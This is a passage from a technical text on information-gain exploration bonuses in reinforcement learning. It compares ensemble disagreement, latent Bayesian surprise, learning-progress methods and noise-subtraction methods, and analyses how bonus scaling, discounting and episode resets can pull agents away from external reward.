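An ensemble is a simpler substitute for a posterior. The designer trains several networks on the same experience, each starting from different random weights. Their predictions should agree where the agent has much experience and differ elsewhere, so the bonus is the variance of the predictions. *InDRiVE* (2025) uses such a bonus to collect experience for an autonomous-driving model, averaging the variance over the dimensions of a learned state.

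Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, work out how disagreement relates to information gain. They treat the M networks as M equally probable hypotheses, so the agent can learn at most log₂ M bits, or about 2.3 bits from the five networks they use, however complex the environment. If v is the variance of the networks' predictions and n the variance of the noise in the environment, the gain from one observation of a single quantity is roughly

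½ log₂(1 + v/n)

as long as this is well below the limit. With v = 1 and n = 1, the gain is 0.5 bits. With v = 1 and n = 100, it is 0.007 bits, because the observation hardly helps to tell the networks apart. The usual bonus, v, is 1 in both cases. It therefore ranks observations correctly only if the noise is about equally strong everywhere.

The variance can also mismeasure uncertainty. If all the networks make the same mistake, their predictions match and the bonus is zero, even though the agent still has something to learn. The bonus can also be positive where nothing is left to learn, because each network has fitted the noise in its limited samples differently.

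Summing disagreement bonuses also counts the same uncertainty repeatedly. Suppose an agent makes three observations about which the networks disagree in the same way, with v = n = 1. The total bonus is three times that of a single observation, but the information gain only doubles, from ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits to ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit, because each observation removes some of the uncertainty that the next would have reduced. Joseph and colleagues correct for this by subtracting from each step's disagreement the part that earlier steps in the same imagined sequence already explain.

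One study compared the corrected bonus, CIG, with six others on twelve tasks, with five runs each and no external reward in training. In a maze of seven rooms, CIG completed about ten times as many episodes as Plan2Explore, which uses the same ensemble without the correction. CIG also had the best average score across all tasks, but Plan2Explore was faster in an easy task where the agent manipulates a few objects.

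A broader comparison, *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026), found no benefit from the added complexity. It put 24 bonuses into one framework, used each to collect experience without external reward, and measured how well the resulting models supported later tasks. Over nine settings, simple disagreement had an average gain of 19.8%, compared with 18.0% for MAX, a more elaborate ensemble method, and 10.7% for CIG. A plain prediction-error bonus achieved 17.7%. The best bonus varied with the environment, so neither comparison identifies an estimator that a designer can adopt without testing.

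### Bayesian surprise in a latent space

A third approach measures beliefs about the state, which change at every step, instead of beliefs about the weights. Mazzaglia, Catal and colleagues (2021), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration via Latent Bayesian Surprise*, train a model with a *latent variable* z, a short internal code for the next state. One network predicts a distribution over z from the current state and action, which serves as the prior. Another network also sees the actual next state and produces the posterior. A third reconstructs the next state from z. The bonus is the divergence between the two distributions:

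D(distribution of z after seeing the next state ‖ distribution of z before)

This requires no trial update for each transition, so it takes much less computation than VIME. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) uses the same kind of divergence in an agent with a learned world model. In worlds small enough for a table of transitions, it calculates a predicted information gain.

The bonus is a true Bayesian surprise, but it measures information about what just happened, not about the rules of the environment, so it can stay high indefinitely after the agent has learned those rules. Suppose a model has learned that a die is fair, and z records which side came up. The prior gives each side a probability of 1/6 and the posterior puts all the probability on the side that came up, so every roll has a surprise of log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, although the agent learns nothing more about the die. The bonus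 fades only if z leaves out the random part of the outcome.

Whether it does so depends on training. Mazzaglia and colleagues tested this with pairs of handwritten digits, in which an image of a 0 was always followed by a 1, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. After enough training, the bonuses for the random and the predictable pairs were about equal, as they should be when there is nothing left to learn from either. The same was true of ensemble disagreement. The latent variable in this test evidently did not behave like the one in the die example, but the definition of the bonus does not rule that behavior out.

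### Learning progress

*Learning progress* is how much better a model predicts after an update than before it. Achiam and Sastry computed it as

ln P_new(next state) − ln P_old(next state)

where the two probabilities come from the model after and before a number of updates. They pointed out that this resembles Bayesian surprise, although the update is an ordinary training step and not an application of Bayes' rule.

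Learning progress works as a measure of information gain only if the model keeps improving. In Achiam and Sastry's MountainCar runs, the model converged so early that the bonus fell to exactly zero, and the agent did poorly. A model can also stop improving because it is too small or learns too slowly, and the bonus will then be zero even though the agent still has more to learn. Across their tasks, surprisal was more reliable than learning progress.

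Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, developed the idea into learning progress monitoring, or LPM. One network predicts the next observation. A second network predicts how large the first one's error was before its latest update. The bonus is

expected log error before the update − actual log error after it

Static on a screen produces errors that vary from frame to frame, but the expected error soon matches their average, so the bonuses cancel out over time.

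Hou and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise and the measure of fit, this bonus is at least the information gain divided by a positive constant. Under one further condition, it is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. Because the inequality sets only a lower limit, a transition with a small gain can still have a large bonus. The bonus may therefore rank two transitions in the wrong order, even though they describe it as a "monotone indicator" of information gain. The proof also averages over many possible settings of the model's weights, while the program averages the past errors of a single model.

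### The noisy TV as a failure of estimation

In the noisy-TV problem, an agent rewarded for prediction error keeps watching static. Its error stays high because it includes noise that no amount of experience removes. An exact information-gain bonus excludes this noise, and *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that the bonus approaches zero as the agent learns. An agent rewarded for estimated information gain can still have the problem if the estimator counts some of the noise as information.

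Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, tried to subtract the noise. Their network predicts both the next observation and the variance of its own error, and the bonus is the squared error minus a multiple of the predicted variance. Once the network has learned to predict high variance for a source of static, the agent gets no bonus for observing it.

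To test this, they planted noise sources that the agent could switch on. In MiniGrid, a set of small room-and-door worlds, one action replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. In the video games Super Mario and Space Invaders, an extra action replaced the next frame with a random photograph. They ran each method five times and compared the subtraction method with four others:

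- plain prediction error on the whole image;
- ICM, which measures prediction error only in features that help to infer the agent's own action;
- random network distillation (RND), in which one network learns to copy the output of a fixed random network, and the bonus is the copying error;
- disagreement within an ensemble.

Without noise, plain prediction error and the subtraction method explored MiniGrid about equally well. With the noise source, prediction error and RND failed, while the subtraction method and the ensemble were almost unaffected. In the two video games, where the agents trained on the bonus alone, the ensemble failed too. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that ensembles fail when the noise source can produce a very large number of different observations. In Mario, the ensemble did even worse with random pixels than with random photographs.

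This qualifies the claim by Joseph and colleagues that ensemble bonuses are immune to such noise "by construction". In their noisy MiniGrid tasks, only CIG and Plan2Explore, the two methods that directly reward ensemble disagreement, still completed a meaningful number of episodes. But disagreement about a noise source disappears only once all the networks have learned to predict its average, which probably takes much longer with full-sized images than with a small grid.

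The subtraction method is sensitive to the setting that controls how readily the network attributes its errors to noise. In a MiniGrid test with noise, the agent reached 92 new states at one value of this setting and only 5 at a value ten times higher. Without noise, the same increase only reduced the number from 100 to 85, so a designer who tuned the method without noise could miss the problem. The predicted variance is also least reliable in unfamiliar states, which an explorer is supposed to reach.

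Noise traps also occur without anyone adding them. In the Atari game Bank Heist, the banks move to random places whenever the player leaves the maze. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that an ICM agent kept driving in and out of the maze while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also could not predict. Applying their subtraction to the agent removed the behaviour.

Hou and colleagues tested LPM with similar distractions. With pairs of handwritten digits, LPM's bonus converged to zero after about 150 training steps for both random and predictable pairs. The subtraction method took about 400 steps and temporarily gave random pairs a larger bonus. In a three-room 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit, agents using LPM visited an average of 1,434 over ten runs when one wall showed random pixels, and 1,340 when an idle action produced a random photograph. Both were the best results for those noisy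 versions. In the version without noise, EDT, which gives a bonus for states far from those already visited in the episode, did best with 1,276.

Hou's and Mazzaglia's groups also both added a noise source to MountainCar. When the agent chose a certain action, the car froze and a random observation appeared. Each group divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and recorded the percentage of cells the agent visited. Mazzaglia's group averaged over eight runs and Hou's over five.

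| Bonus | Mazzaglia and colleagues, no noise | Same, with noise | Hou and colleagues, no noise | Same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Bayesian surprise | 91.8 | 82.4 | | |
| VIME | 89.6 | 69.4 | | |
| Ensemble disagreement | 90.9 | 68.8 | 91.2 | 61.0 |
| Learning progress (LPM) | | | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| ICM | 91.8 | 28.8 | 90.9 | 12.8 |
| RND | 67.4 | 30.8 | 45.5 | 28.0 |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | | | 33.0 | 13.2 |

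The two groups agree that ICM explores very well without noise but that its coverage collapses with it, and that disagreement loses between a quarter and a third of its coverage. LPM loses the smallest share in Hou's test, but it starts from a lower level. Its 6-point lead over the ensemble is also small compared with the standard deviation between its runs, which was about 15 points. The subtraction method performed badly even without noise, contrary to its developers' own results. In a second version of Mazzaglia's test, where the car kept rolling while the agent watched the noise, VIME covered 84.1% and latent Bayesian surprise 87.0%.

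Hou and colleagues also combined the bonus with external reward in Atari games, where idle actions brought up random photographs. In Space Invaders, this noise lowered LPM's score by 3.9%, while the method that had been best without noise lost its entire score. In Montezuma's Revenge without added noise, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, and RND needed at least twice as many. The evidence favours estimators that track learning over those that track error, but the ranking among estimators that track learning depends on the task and on who ran the test.

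### Why a running median can keep the bonus alive

Rescaling even a good estimate of information gain can keep the bonus from shrinking as the model learns. VIME divides its estimate by a running median, which makes the bonus weight η easier to choose because the bonus has a similar size in every task. But this also raises the effective weight, η / running median, as the model improves. If the typical divergence falls to a thousandth of its initial size, the effective weight rises a thousandfold.

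Suppose the surprise from a transition is 1/N after N visits, in line with Baldi's result for simple models, and an agent has visited one room 100 times and another 400 times. The surprise is 0.01 in the first room and 0.0025 in the second. Dividing by a running median of 0.005 gives information terms of 2 and 0.5. After 100 times as many visits to each room, the surprise is 0.0001 in the first and 0.000025 in the second. If the running median has fallen in proportion, to 0.00005, the information terms are still 2 and 0.5. The agent has as strong an incentive as before to prefer the first room, although it has almost nothing left to learn in either.

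Houthooft and colleagues argue that the division does no harm because the variance of the divergences approaches zero once the model has learned everything. In the example, the variance does approach zero, falling by a factor of 10,000, but the ratio between the two rooms, which determines the bonus after the division, stays the same.

Even if all transitions became equally informative, the information term would settle at 1, not 0, and the agent would receive η at every step. This constant bonus doesn't change which behavior earns the most reward if all episodes have the same length, but it can discourage the agent from reaching a goal that ends the episode. With η = 0.01 and a limit of 500 steps, an agent that reaches a goal with a reward of 1 after 100 steps gives up 400 × 0.01 = 4 in later bonuses, ignoring discounting, so it would earn more combined reward by avoiding the goal.

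Barron and colleagues divide by the median of the last ten average divergences, which has the same effect. Achiam and Sastry use a safer rule:

η = η₀ / max(1, average size of the raw bonus)

where η₀ is the average bonus that the designer wants. While the raw bonus averages more than 1, the rule holds the scaled bonus at η₀. Once the average falls below 1, η remains at η₀ and the bonus can fade. The threshold of 1 is arbitrary and depends on the units, so a designer may have to rescale the raw bonus first, using a constant that stays fixed for the rest of training.

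## Sparse, delayed and terminal rewards

Until an agent finds its first external reward, the combined reward is just the bonus, provided that actions carry no penalty. The bonus weight η then doesn't affect which policy is best, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies. A larger η may speed up or disrupt a particular learning program, but it changes the agent's goal only once there is external reward to give up. A designer who chooses η by how soon the agent finds its first reward therefore learns little about how that weight will affect the agent afterwards.

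The bonus can help an agent make substantial progress in this phase. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with only the RND bonus, which measures novelty rather than information gain. In the best setting, one agent found 21 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and four of the five runs reached a best score of 6,700, above the human average of 4,753. The agents scored because they had to collect keys and open doors to reach new rooms. Their scores were not consistently high, since they had no reason to repeat an action once its result was familiar.

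Finding the reward is the main difficulty only when most episodes end without one. A chess program that plays against itself sees a win or a draw in every game, so it doesn't need a bonus to discover that winning is possible. It needs to work out which moves led to the win, and an information bonus for move 12 is the same size whether or not that move helped. The factory controller that receives a reward every minute for yesterday's decisions has the same problem. A delay also puts the external reward at a disadvantage to the bonus, which arrives immediately. Burda and colleagues give an example from Montezuma's Revenge, where the level has four keys and six doors, and the last two doors stand in a row. To open both, the agent must leave two easier doors shut and forgo the immediate reward for opening them. The bonus for saving keys was too small to offset that loss, and the agents rarely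 did it. A terminal reward adds another problem, because collecting it ends the episode and the agent loses any bonuses it could still have earned there.

### How information adds up over time

An agent has to plan ahead to reach distant information, just as it does to reach a distant reward. Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, worked out when an agent can add up information gains as it would add up ordinary rewards. Let b₀ be its belief now, b₁ its belief after one observation and b₂ its belief after a second. Before the agent has made either observation,

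E[D(b₂ ‖ b₀)] = E[D(b₁ ‖ b₀)] + E[D(b₂ ‖ b₁)]

where the expectations use the agent's own probabilities. In a plan, then, the gains add up, but the surprises along an actual path do not, as the locked door showed. Over 1,000 random draws from a distribution with three outcomes, Sun and colleagues found that the sum of the surprises rose steadily, while the divergence from the original belief went up and down.

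Because expected gains add up, an agent can plan for information with the equation

Q(h, a) = information gain of a + γE[max over a′ of Q(h′, a′)]

This is the Bayes-adaptive equation with information in place of external reward, and the computation needed to solve it also grows exponentially with the number of steps. Sun and colleagues therefore propose an approximation. At each step, the agent treats its estimated transition probabilities as true and the current information gain of each action as a fixed reward. It solves this ordinary decision problem, takes one action, updates its beliefs and repeats the process. The approximation ignores the fact that the agent will learn less from a second visit than from the first, but this matters less as the agent gains experience. If the agent has tried every action in every state at least c times, the relative error in the values is at most proportional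 to 1/c in the long run.

The gains shrink about as fast as in Baldi's simple models. For an action with S possible next states, the expected gain is less than (S − 1)/(2n) nats, where n is the number of observations plus the number that the prior is equivalent to. The total gain can still grow without limit. Over T tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, the expected total grows in proportion to the logarithm of T, whereas the locked door could never yield more than 0.469 bits on average. Tossing eventually stops being worthwhile if each observation reduces external reward. With a reduction of 0.05 per toss and η = 1, the expected gain no longer makes up for the loss once n reaches 10.

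Sun and colleagues tested four agents in a world with two clusters of five states, joined by a corridor of 50. Moves in the corridor were predictable and those in the clusters were random, so nearly everything worth learning was at the two ends. In a typical run of 4,000 steps, an agent that moved at random had difficulty crossing the corridor. A Q-learning agent rewarded for past surprises never left the first cluster, because the corridor became uninformative after a few attempts and the agent learned to avoid it. A greedy agent, which always chose the action with the highest immediate gain, crossed the corridor, but the planning agent learned clearly faster, especially at the start.

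Greedy choice did worse in Little and Sommer's experiments, which averaged results over 200 worlds of each type. In mazes of 36 rooms, where 30 hidden transporters sent the agent back to the same trap, greedy agents did no better than random ones. Planning ten steps ahead made the largest difference in these mazes, and giving the planner the true layout improved its learning only a little more. In small worlds where any action could lead almost anywhere, random action was already close to the best possible. Mobin, Arnemann and Sommer explain in *Information-based learning by agents in unbounded state spaces* that greedy choice fails when a stretch with little to learn separates the agent from places with much to learn. A sparse reward at the end of a long, predictable path is hard to reach for the same reason.

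Knowledge gathered without external reward can help an agent earn that reward later. In a benchmark with a chain of five states, one action gives a reward of 2 immediately, while the other gives 10 but only at the far end. Mobin and colleagues let their agent seek information for 120 steps, then plan once for external reward and follow that plan for the remaining 880. It earned 3,182 on average, out of a possible 3,658. The best earlier method in their comparison earned 3,158, a difference within the margin of error. They chose 120 steps because that number worked well in this task.

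### The proof that the bonus fades

If the bonus eventually disappears, the agent is left with the external objective. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves this for exact information gain when the next state is an unknown function of the current state and action plus Gaussian noise, the prior gives some probability to models arbitrarily close to the true one, and enough data can distinguish the true model from the others. Under these assumptions, the information gain of another transition converges to zero as the number of observations grows, and the value of each state under the combined reward converges to its value under the external reward alone.

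For the speed, Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis assume that the belief about the function is a Gaussian process, a standard probability distribution over smooth functions. The gain then falls at least as fast as

n^(−1/(2 + d/α))

where d is the number of dimensions of the state and action together, and α measures the smoothness of the true function. With α = 2 and d = 2, the agent needs up to 1,000 times as much data to reduce this limit to a tenth. With d = 6, it needs up to 100,000 times as much, and with d = 35, about 3 × 10¹⁹ times. The gain may fall much faster than the limit, but in the last case the guarantee has no practical force.

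The rate also applies to data collected at random, and an agent that stays in one place learns nothing about other places. Sun and colleagues prove that their planning agent avoids this problem in small worlds where it can get from any state to any other, because it tries every action in every state infinitely often. It will therefore find any reward that exists, though the proof gives no limit on how long this takes.

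### A planner for sparse rewards

VIME and similar methods compute the bonus only after a transition has taken place. Caron and colleagues compute the expected gain in advance, with a method they call Predictive Trajectory Sampling with Bayesian Exploration (PTS-BE). It repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment and stores what happens.
2. An ensemble of networks, or another Bayesian model, learns to predict the next state and the external reward.
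3. Starting from the current state, the program imagines K sequences of J steps, in which the current policy picks the actions and the model supplies the outcomes.
4. The program adds η × (expected information gain) to each predicted reward and improves the policy on the imagined steps.

For an ensemble, the expected gain is the entropy of the networks' averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If all the networks predict the same noise, the two terms are equal and the bonus is zero.

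The first test was a noisy version of MountainCar with only 1,000 steps, where an agent that never gets the car out of the valley scores −1,000. Over 20 runs with J = 100 and K = 10, the planner with the information bonus solved the task 17 times when the noise was constant and 18 times when it varied with the car's position and speed. With a bonus for the entropy of the prediction, which includes the noise, the same planner succeeded 10 and 8 times, respectively. With constant noise, its average score was −425 with the information bonus and −842 with the entropy bonus. An agent that received the information bonus without planning scored −1,000. It probably needed many more steps, since even random actions took about 10,000 steps to cover 90% of the states.

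The second test was a row of 50 states with a reward of 1 at the far end and a distracting reward of 0.001 next to the start. The planner did better than PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, whether PPO had no bonus, a prediction-error bonus or VIME's bonus. In a row of 100 states, where the far end is at least 98 moves away, the planner covered every state in about 150 steps. Using Gaussian processes to represent the belief worked only marginally better than using ensembles.

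To separate the effects of planning and the bonus, Caron and colleagues tested a standard algorithm and the planner, each with and without the bonus, in four simulated mazes with a reward of 1 at the goal. The planner with the bonus generally reached the goal in the fewest steps, and its lead was largest in the three mazes with obstacles. Planning without the bonus hardly helped, since a planner can't plan toward a reward it has never encountered.

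In the last test, a four-legged robot had to walk to a goal in one of two open mazes. Only the full method reached the goal in both, taking an average of 7.3 steps in the small maze and 15.2 in the large one, where a step probably covers more than one motor command. Caron and colleagues added a frequent reward for walking, so this test is not evidence about sparse rewards. In all these tasks, the agent also earns external reward by exploring widely, so the results show how quickly it finds a reward but not whether the bonus later distracts it. The planner also needs much more computation than simpler methods, so it is worthwhile mainly when real experience is hard to collect.

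### When the bonus fades before the agent finds the reward

The proof doesn't establish whether the agent has found the reward by the time the bonus has faded. *Go-Explore* (2019) describes one way the agent can fail to find it. An agent starts between two mazes, explores part of the west maze, happens to turn east, and stays there until nothing new remains. It has already used up the bonus near the west entrance, so no reward leads it back to the unexplored part of the west maze. *First return, then explore* (2020) calls this *detachment*. The agent has to relearn the way to the edge of the known area, and if it needed the bonus to get there before, it will fail without it. The Go-Explore method avoids the problem by storing promising states, returning to one of them without exploring on the way, and exploring from there.

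Detachment is a failure of memory and planning, since the unexplored part still offers information. Exploration can also fail because the information runs out. If the same four moves work the same way in every room of a building, a neural network may learn the dynamics from a few rooms. The bonus then approaches zero everywhere, even though the agent has never seen the room with the reward. Raising η is a poor remedy because it also magnifies errors in the information-gain estimate.

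Measuring information about the location of the reward would help. Suppose the agent knows that the reward is in one of 100 rooms, all equally likely. Checking the first room has an expected gain of 0.08 bits. If the agent still hasn't found the reward when ten rooms remain, checking another has an expected gain of 0.47 bits. With two rooms left, the expected gain is 1 bit. This bonus grows as the search goes on and disappears when the agent knows where the reward is. It requires a prior belief that there is a reward to find, which a network trained only on zero rewards does not have.

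Another option is a bonus that recovers after it fades. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) mentions Dyna-Q+, an agent Richard Sutton described in 1990, whose bonus for a state grows with the time since its last visit. Such a bonus sends the agent back to neglected states, but it never fades permanently, so it can cause lasting distortion.

### How discounting tilts the balance

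In the two-door task, the misleading inspection B beats the useful inspection A when η is above 0.57. Now suppose that the cost and the bonus of an inspection still come immediately, but the payout of 10 or 6 comes 100 steps later. With γ = 0.99, a payout keeps 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366 of its value. The combined returns are

A: 0.366 × 10 − 1 + η = 2.66 + η

B: 0.366 × 6 − 1 + 8η = 1.20 + 8η

so B now wins from η = 0.21. A designer who tuned η to 0.3 in a version without the delay would get an agent that makes the wrong inspection in the version with it.

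| Delay of the payout (steps) | η above which B beats A, γ = 0.99 | Same, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| 200 | A is never the best choice | 0.47 |

With γ = 0.99 and a delay of 152 steps or more, no bonus weight leads the agent to choose A. At low weights it takes the safe option without inspecting, and at higher weights it chooses B. Skipping the inspection is correct if the designer does value a payout 200 steps away at 13% of an immediate one. But designers often choose γ to make learning stable, and in that case the discount changes the task even before they add a bonus.

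The same issue arises in language models trained with a reward for a correct answer and a smaller one for correct formatting. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts only the correctness reward, whereas popular training software discounts both. With γ = 0.999, a correct answer after 1,000 tokens earns 0.37 of its full reward, so an undiscounted formatting reward has 2.7 times its intended weight relative to correctness. This relative weight increases with the length of the answer.

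### Postponing the end of the episode

Suppose an agent stands next to a goal that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, with γ = 0.95 and η = 1. The agent can also wait and gain information, 0.5 bits on the first step and then half as much on each step as on the one before. Waiting one step reduces the value of the goal from 1 to 0.95, so the agent waits as long as the next bonus is above 0.05. The fourth bonus is 0.0625 and the fifth is 0.031, so it waits four steps and then goes to the goal. This raises its combined return from 1 to 1.72 but lowers its external return from 1 to 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

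If the agent keeps its beliefs between episodes, the loss occurs only once. In the next episode the first bonus is 0.031, and the agent goes straight to the goal. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) distinguishes the return of one episode from the *lifetime return*, which covers all of the agent's episodes. Losing 0.19 in the first episode lowers that episode's return but may raise the lifetime return if what the agent learned is useful later.

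Suppose a faulty estimator gives the agent a constant 0.06 per step, perhaps because it counts noise as information. Waiting a step then always adds more to the agent's return than the 0.05 lost by delaying the goal. An agent that never finishes collects 0.06/(1 − 0.95) = 1.2, which is more than the 1 at the goal, and its external return is zero. In general, a constant bonus has this effect when η × bonus exceeds (1 − γ) × the terminal reward. A higher γ protected the agent from inspection B, but it makes this problem worse because a smaller bonus is enough to cause it. At γ = 0.99, a constant bonus just above 0.01 is enough.

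### Separate value estimates

Some programs estimate the future sums of the external reward and the bonus separately, because the two need different treatment. V_E estimates the external return, and V_I estimates the return from the bonus, including the bonus weight. The agent acts on V_E + V_I.

This separation doesn't protect the external objective by itself. *Agent57* (2020), which describes an agent for Atari games, proves that two separate estimates can converge to the same combined values as a single one, because the agent still chooses the action with the highest sum. Separate estimates do let the designer give each one its own discount factor, and let one continue past the end of an episode while the other stops there.

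Burda and colleagues tried these options in Montezuma's Revenge. Raising the external discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising the bonus's discount factor as well made it worse. The size of these effects is uncertain, because the average score of the best setting changed considerably when they ran it ten more times. In the two-door task with a delay of 100 steps, the same change to the external discount factor raises the weight at which B wins from 0.21 to 0.52.

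Discounting the two rewards at different rates can also make an agent inconsistent. Suppose the agent next to the goal discounts the external reward by 0.999 and a constant bonus of 0.06 by 0.9. It values finishing now at 1 and finishing after one more step at 0.06 + 0.999 = 1.059, so it waits. At the next step it faces the same choice and waits again. It may therefore keep postponing, even though it values waiting forever at only 0.06/(1 − 0.9) = 0.6, which is less than the value of finishing now.

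Letting the bonus estimate continue past the end of the episode can solve this problem. If every step yields 0.06 both before and after a restart, the agent loses no bonus by finishing, and only the external reward affects its choice. If the faulty bonus exists only next to the goal, the agent may still stay there instead of finishing. Burda and colleagues used the same design for a different reason. An agent that expects all bonuses to stop at "game over" avoids risky moves that could lead to new rooms. They kept the external estimate within the episode because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, lose the game on purpose and repeat this forever. In their tests, agents whose bonus estimate continued past "game over" found more rooms but scored about the same.

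With these settings, Burda and colleagues compared RND with an agent that had no bonus but the same external discount factor. RND scored 8,152 against 2,497 in Montezuma's Revenge, 1,859 against 0 in Venture and 8,666 against 105 in Private Eye. The bonus made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris, and neither agent found a positive reward in Pitfall!. The benefit of separate estimates on their own is less clear. When both kinds of return stopped at the end of the episode, a single estimate did slightly better than two, but *RLeXplore* (2024) reports that two estimates beat one in a maze task with sparse rewards.

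### Whether the bonus should start afresh in each episode

Designers also choose between a *lifelong* bonus, which depends on everything the agent has experienced, and an *episodic* bonus, which depends only on the current episode. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared the two using simple counts. Their lifelong bonus was 1/√N after N visits to a position, and their episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit to a position in an episode. In the main task, the agent had to cross six rooms with walls of lava, and it received a reward only at the exit. Each episode used a map picked at random from a fixed set. Without a bonus, the agent scored almost nothing.

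| Task | Number of maps | What the bonus counts | Lifelong bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava rooms | 1 | positions | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Lava rooms | 3 | positions | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Lava rooms | 5 | positions | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| Lava rooms | 10 | positions | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Lava rooms | unlimited | positions | 0.00 | 0.87 |
| Corridors | 1 | positions | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Lava rooms | unlimited | messages | 0.99 | 0.59 |
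| Key and door | unlimited | messages | 0.97 | 0.89 |

The lifelong bonus failed with many maps because visits to a position on one map used up the bonus for the same position on all the others. The episodic bonus failed in the corridors, most of which are dead ends, because every corridor has the same bonus in each new episode, which gives the agent no reason to try a different one. When the bonus counted the game's text messages, such as the one announcing a key, the lifelong version worked even on maps that never repeated, because a message means the same on every map.

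With an information-gain bonus, the agent should reset its beliefs about whatever the environment changes between episodes and keep the rest. For example, it should forget where the lava was, because the positions change with each map, but remember that keys open doors. If the agent that postpones the goal forgets everything after each episode, the bonus starts at 0.5 bits every time, and the agent loses 0.19 of external return in every episode. The proof that the bonus fades doesn't apply in this case, because the agent discards its beliefs before they converge.

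Henaff and colleagues found that multiplying an episodic bonus by a lifelong one worked more reliably across both kinds of task than using either alone. Their best version, which used RND as the lifelong bonus, achieved the highest overall score at the time on 16 tasks from MiniHack, a suite of small dungeon games. Such a product also shrinks as the lifelong bonus shrinks, so it can guide the agent through a new map early in training without rewarding it forever for exploring every map.

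## How the bonus can pull an agent away from its task

A bonus that fades to zero can still reduce external reward before it fades, and some bonuses never fade. In both cases, the weight η determines how much external reward the agent will give up for information. At η = 0.6, an agent that plans well for the combined reward will give up as much as 0.6 units of external reward to learn one more bit.

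The agent gives up no more external reward than it must for the information it gains. If another policy brought at least as much information and more external reward, it would have a higher combined return, and the agent would choose it. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* therefore treats the combined reward as a way of maximizing external reward subject to a minimum amount of exploration. But designers seldom want exploration for its own sake, so any external reward that the agent gives up to meet the minimum, and does not earn back later, is a loss.

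### A limit on the loss

The limit on the loss at the locked door extends to any agent that has finitely many hypotheses, updates its beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule and plans perfectly. Let J(π) be the expected external return of a policy π, and I(π) the total information that the policy is expected to bring, both calculated from the agent's prior. Let π\* be the policy with the highest J, and π′ the policy with the highest J + ηI. Since no policy beats π′ on the combined reward,

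J(π′) + ηI(π′) ≥ J(π\*) + ηI(π\*)

and therefore

J(π\*) − J(π′) ≤ η × [I(π′) − I(π\*)]

The left side is the loss of external return, and the right side is η times the extra information that π′ collects. An agent cannot expect to gain more information than it lacks, so I(π′) is at most H, the entropy of the prior. I(π\*) is never negative. This gives a second, looser limit:

J(π\*) − J(π′) ≤ ηH

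In the two-door task, the prior entropy is 9 bits, with 1 bit for the location of the prize and 8 for the irrelevant number. At η = 0.6, inspection A has a combined return of 9 + 0.6 × 1 = 9.6, and inspection B has 5 + 0.6 × 8 = 9.8. The agent therefore chooses B and loses 9 − 5 = 4 in external return. The first limit on this loss is 0.6 × (8 − 1) = 4.2, and the second is 0.6 × 9 = 5.4.

Both limits also hold with discounting, provided the first uses discounted information. The expected gain at each step is never negative, so discounting can only reduce the total gain. The argument also works from any later time if H is replaced by the entropy of the agent's current belief. If the agent keeps its beliefs over N episodes and does not discount, its average loss per episode is at most ηH/N, which approaches zero as N grows.

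The limits are averages over the agent's prior, so the loss in a particular environment can be larger. If the prior leaves out the true environment, the limits guarantee nothing about the loss there. The second limit can also be too loose to be useful. With 10,000 bits of prior entropy and η = 0.01, it is 100, even if the highest possible return in the task is 1.

The number of hypotheses can be infinite, as long as the prior over them has finite entropy. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) construct such a prior over all computable environments, meaning those whose probabilities a program could calculate. The longer the shortest program that describes an environment, the lower its prior probability, which falls fast enough to keep the entropy finite.

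### Continuous unknowns

Neural networks and most physical models have continuous parameters. Specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many digits, so an agent can keep learning about one forever, and no finite H limits the total information it gains. For example, suppose an agent estimates an unknown mean from noisy readings, and the variance of its prior equals the variance of the noise. After n readings it has gained ½ log₂(1 + n) bits.

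| Readings so far | Total information (bits) | Gain from the next reading (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 3.33 | 0.0071 |
| 1,000 | 4.98 | 0.00072 |
| 1,000,000 | 9.97 | 0.00000072 |

Each doubling of the data eventually adds about half a bit for each parameter. A model with 10,000 parameters and a million readings of each has gained about 100,000 bits, and the total is still rising. The first limit still holds, but it rises too.

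As with the tosses of a coin of unknown bias, the agent stops once the gain from a reading falls below the penalty for taking it. If the penalty is 0.05 per reading and η = 1, the agent stops after 13 readings and loses 0.65 in total. If the penalty is only 0.005, it takes 143 readings and loses 0.715. In general, it stops after about 0.72η/penalty readings, so it loses at most about 0.72η for each parameter, however small the penalty is. This limit holds only if the penalty is fixed. If the penalty also falls toward zero in step with the gain, the agent never stops, and its total loss grows with the logarithm of the amount of data.

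### Facts that do not matter

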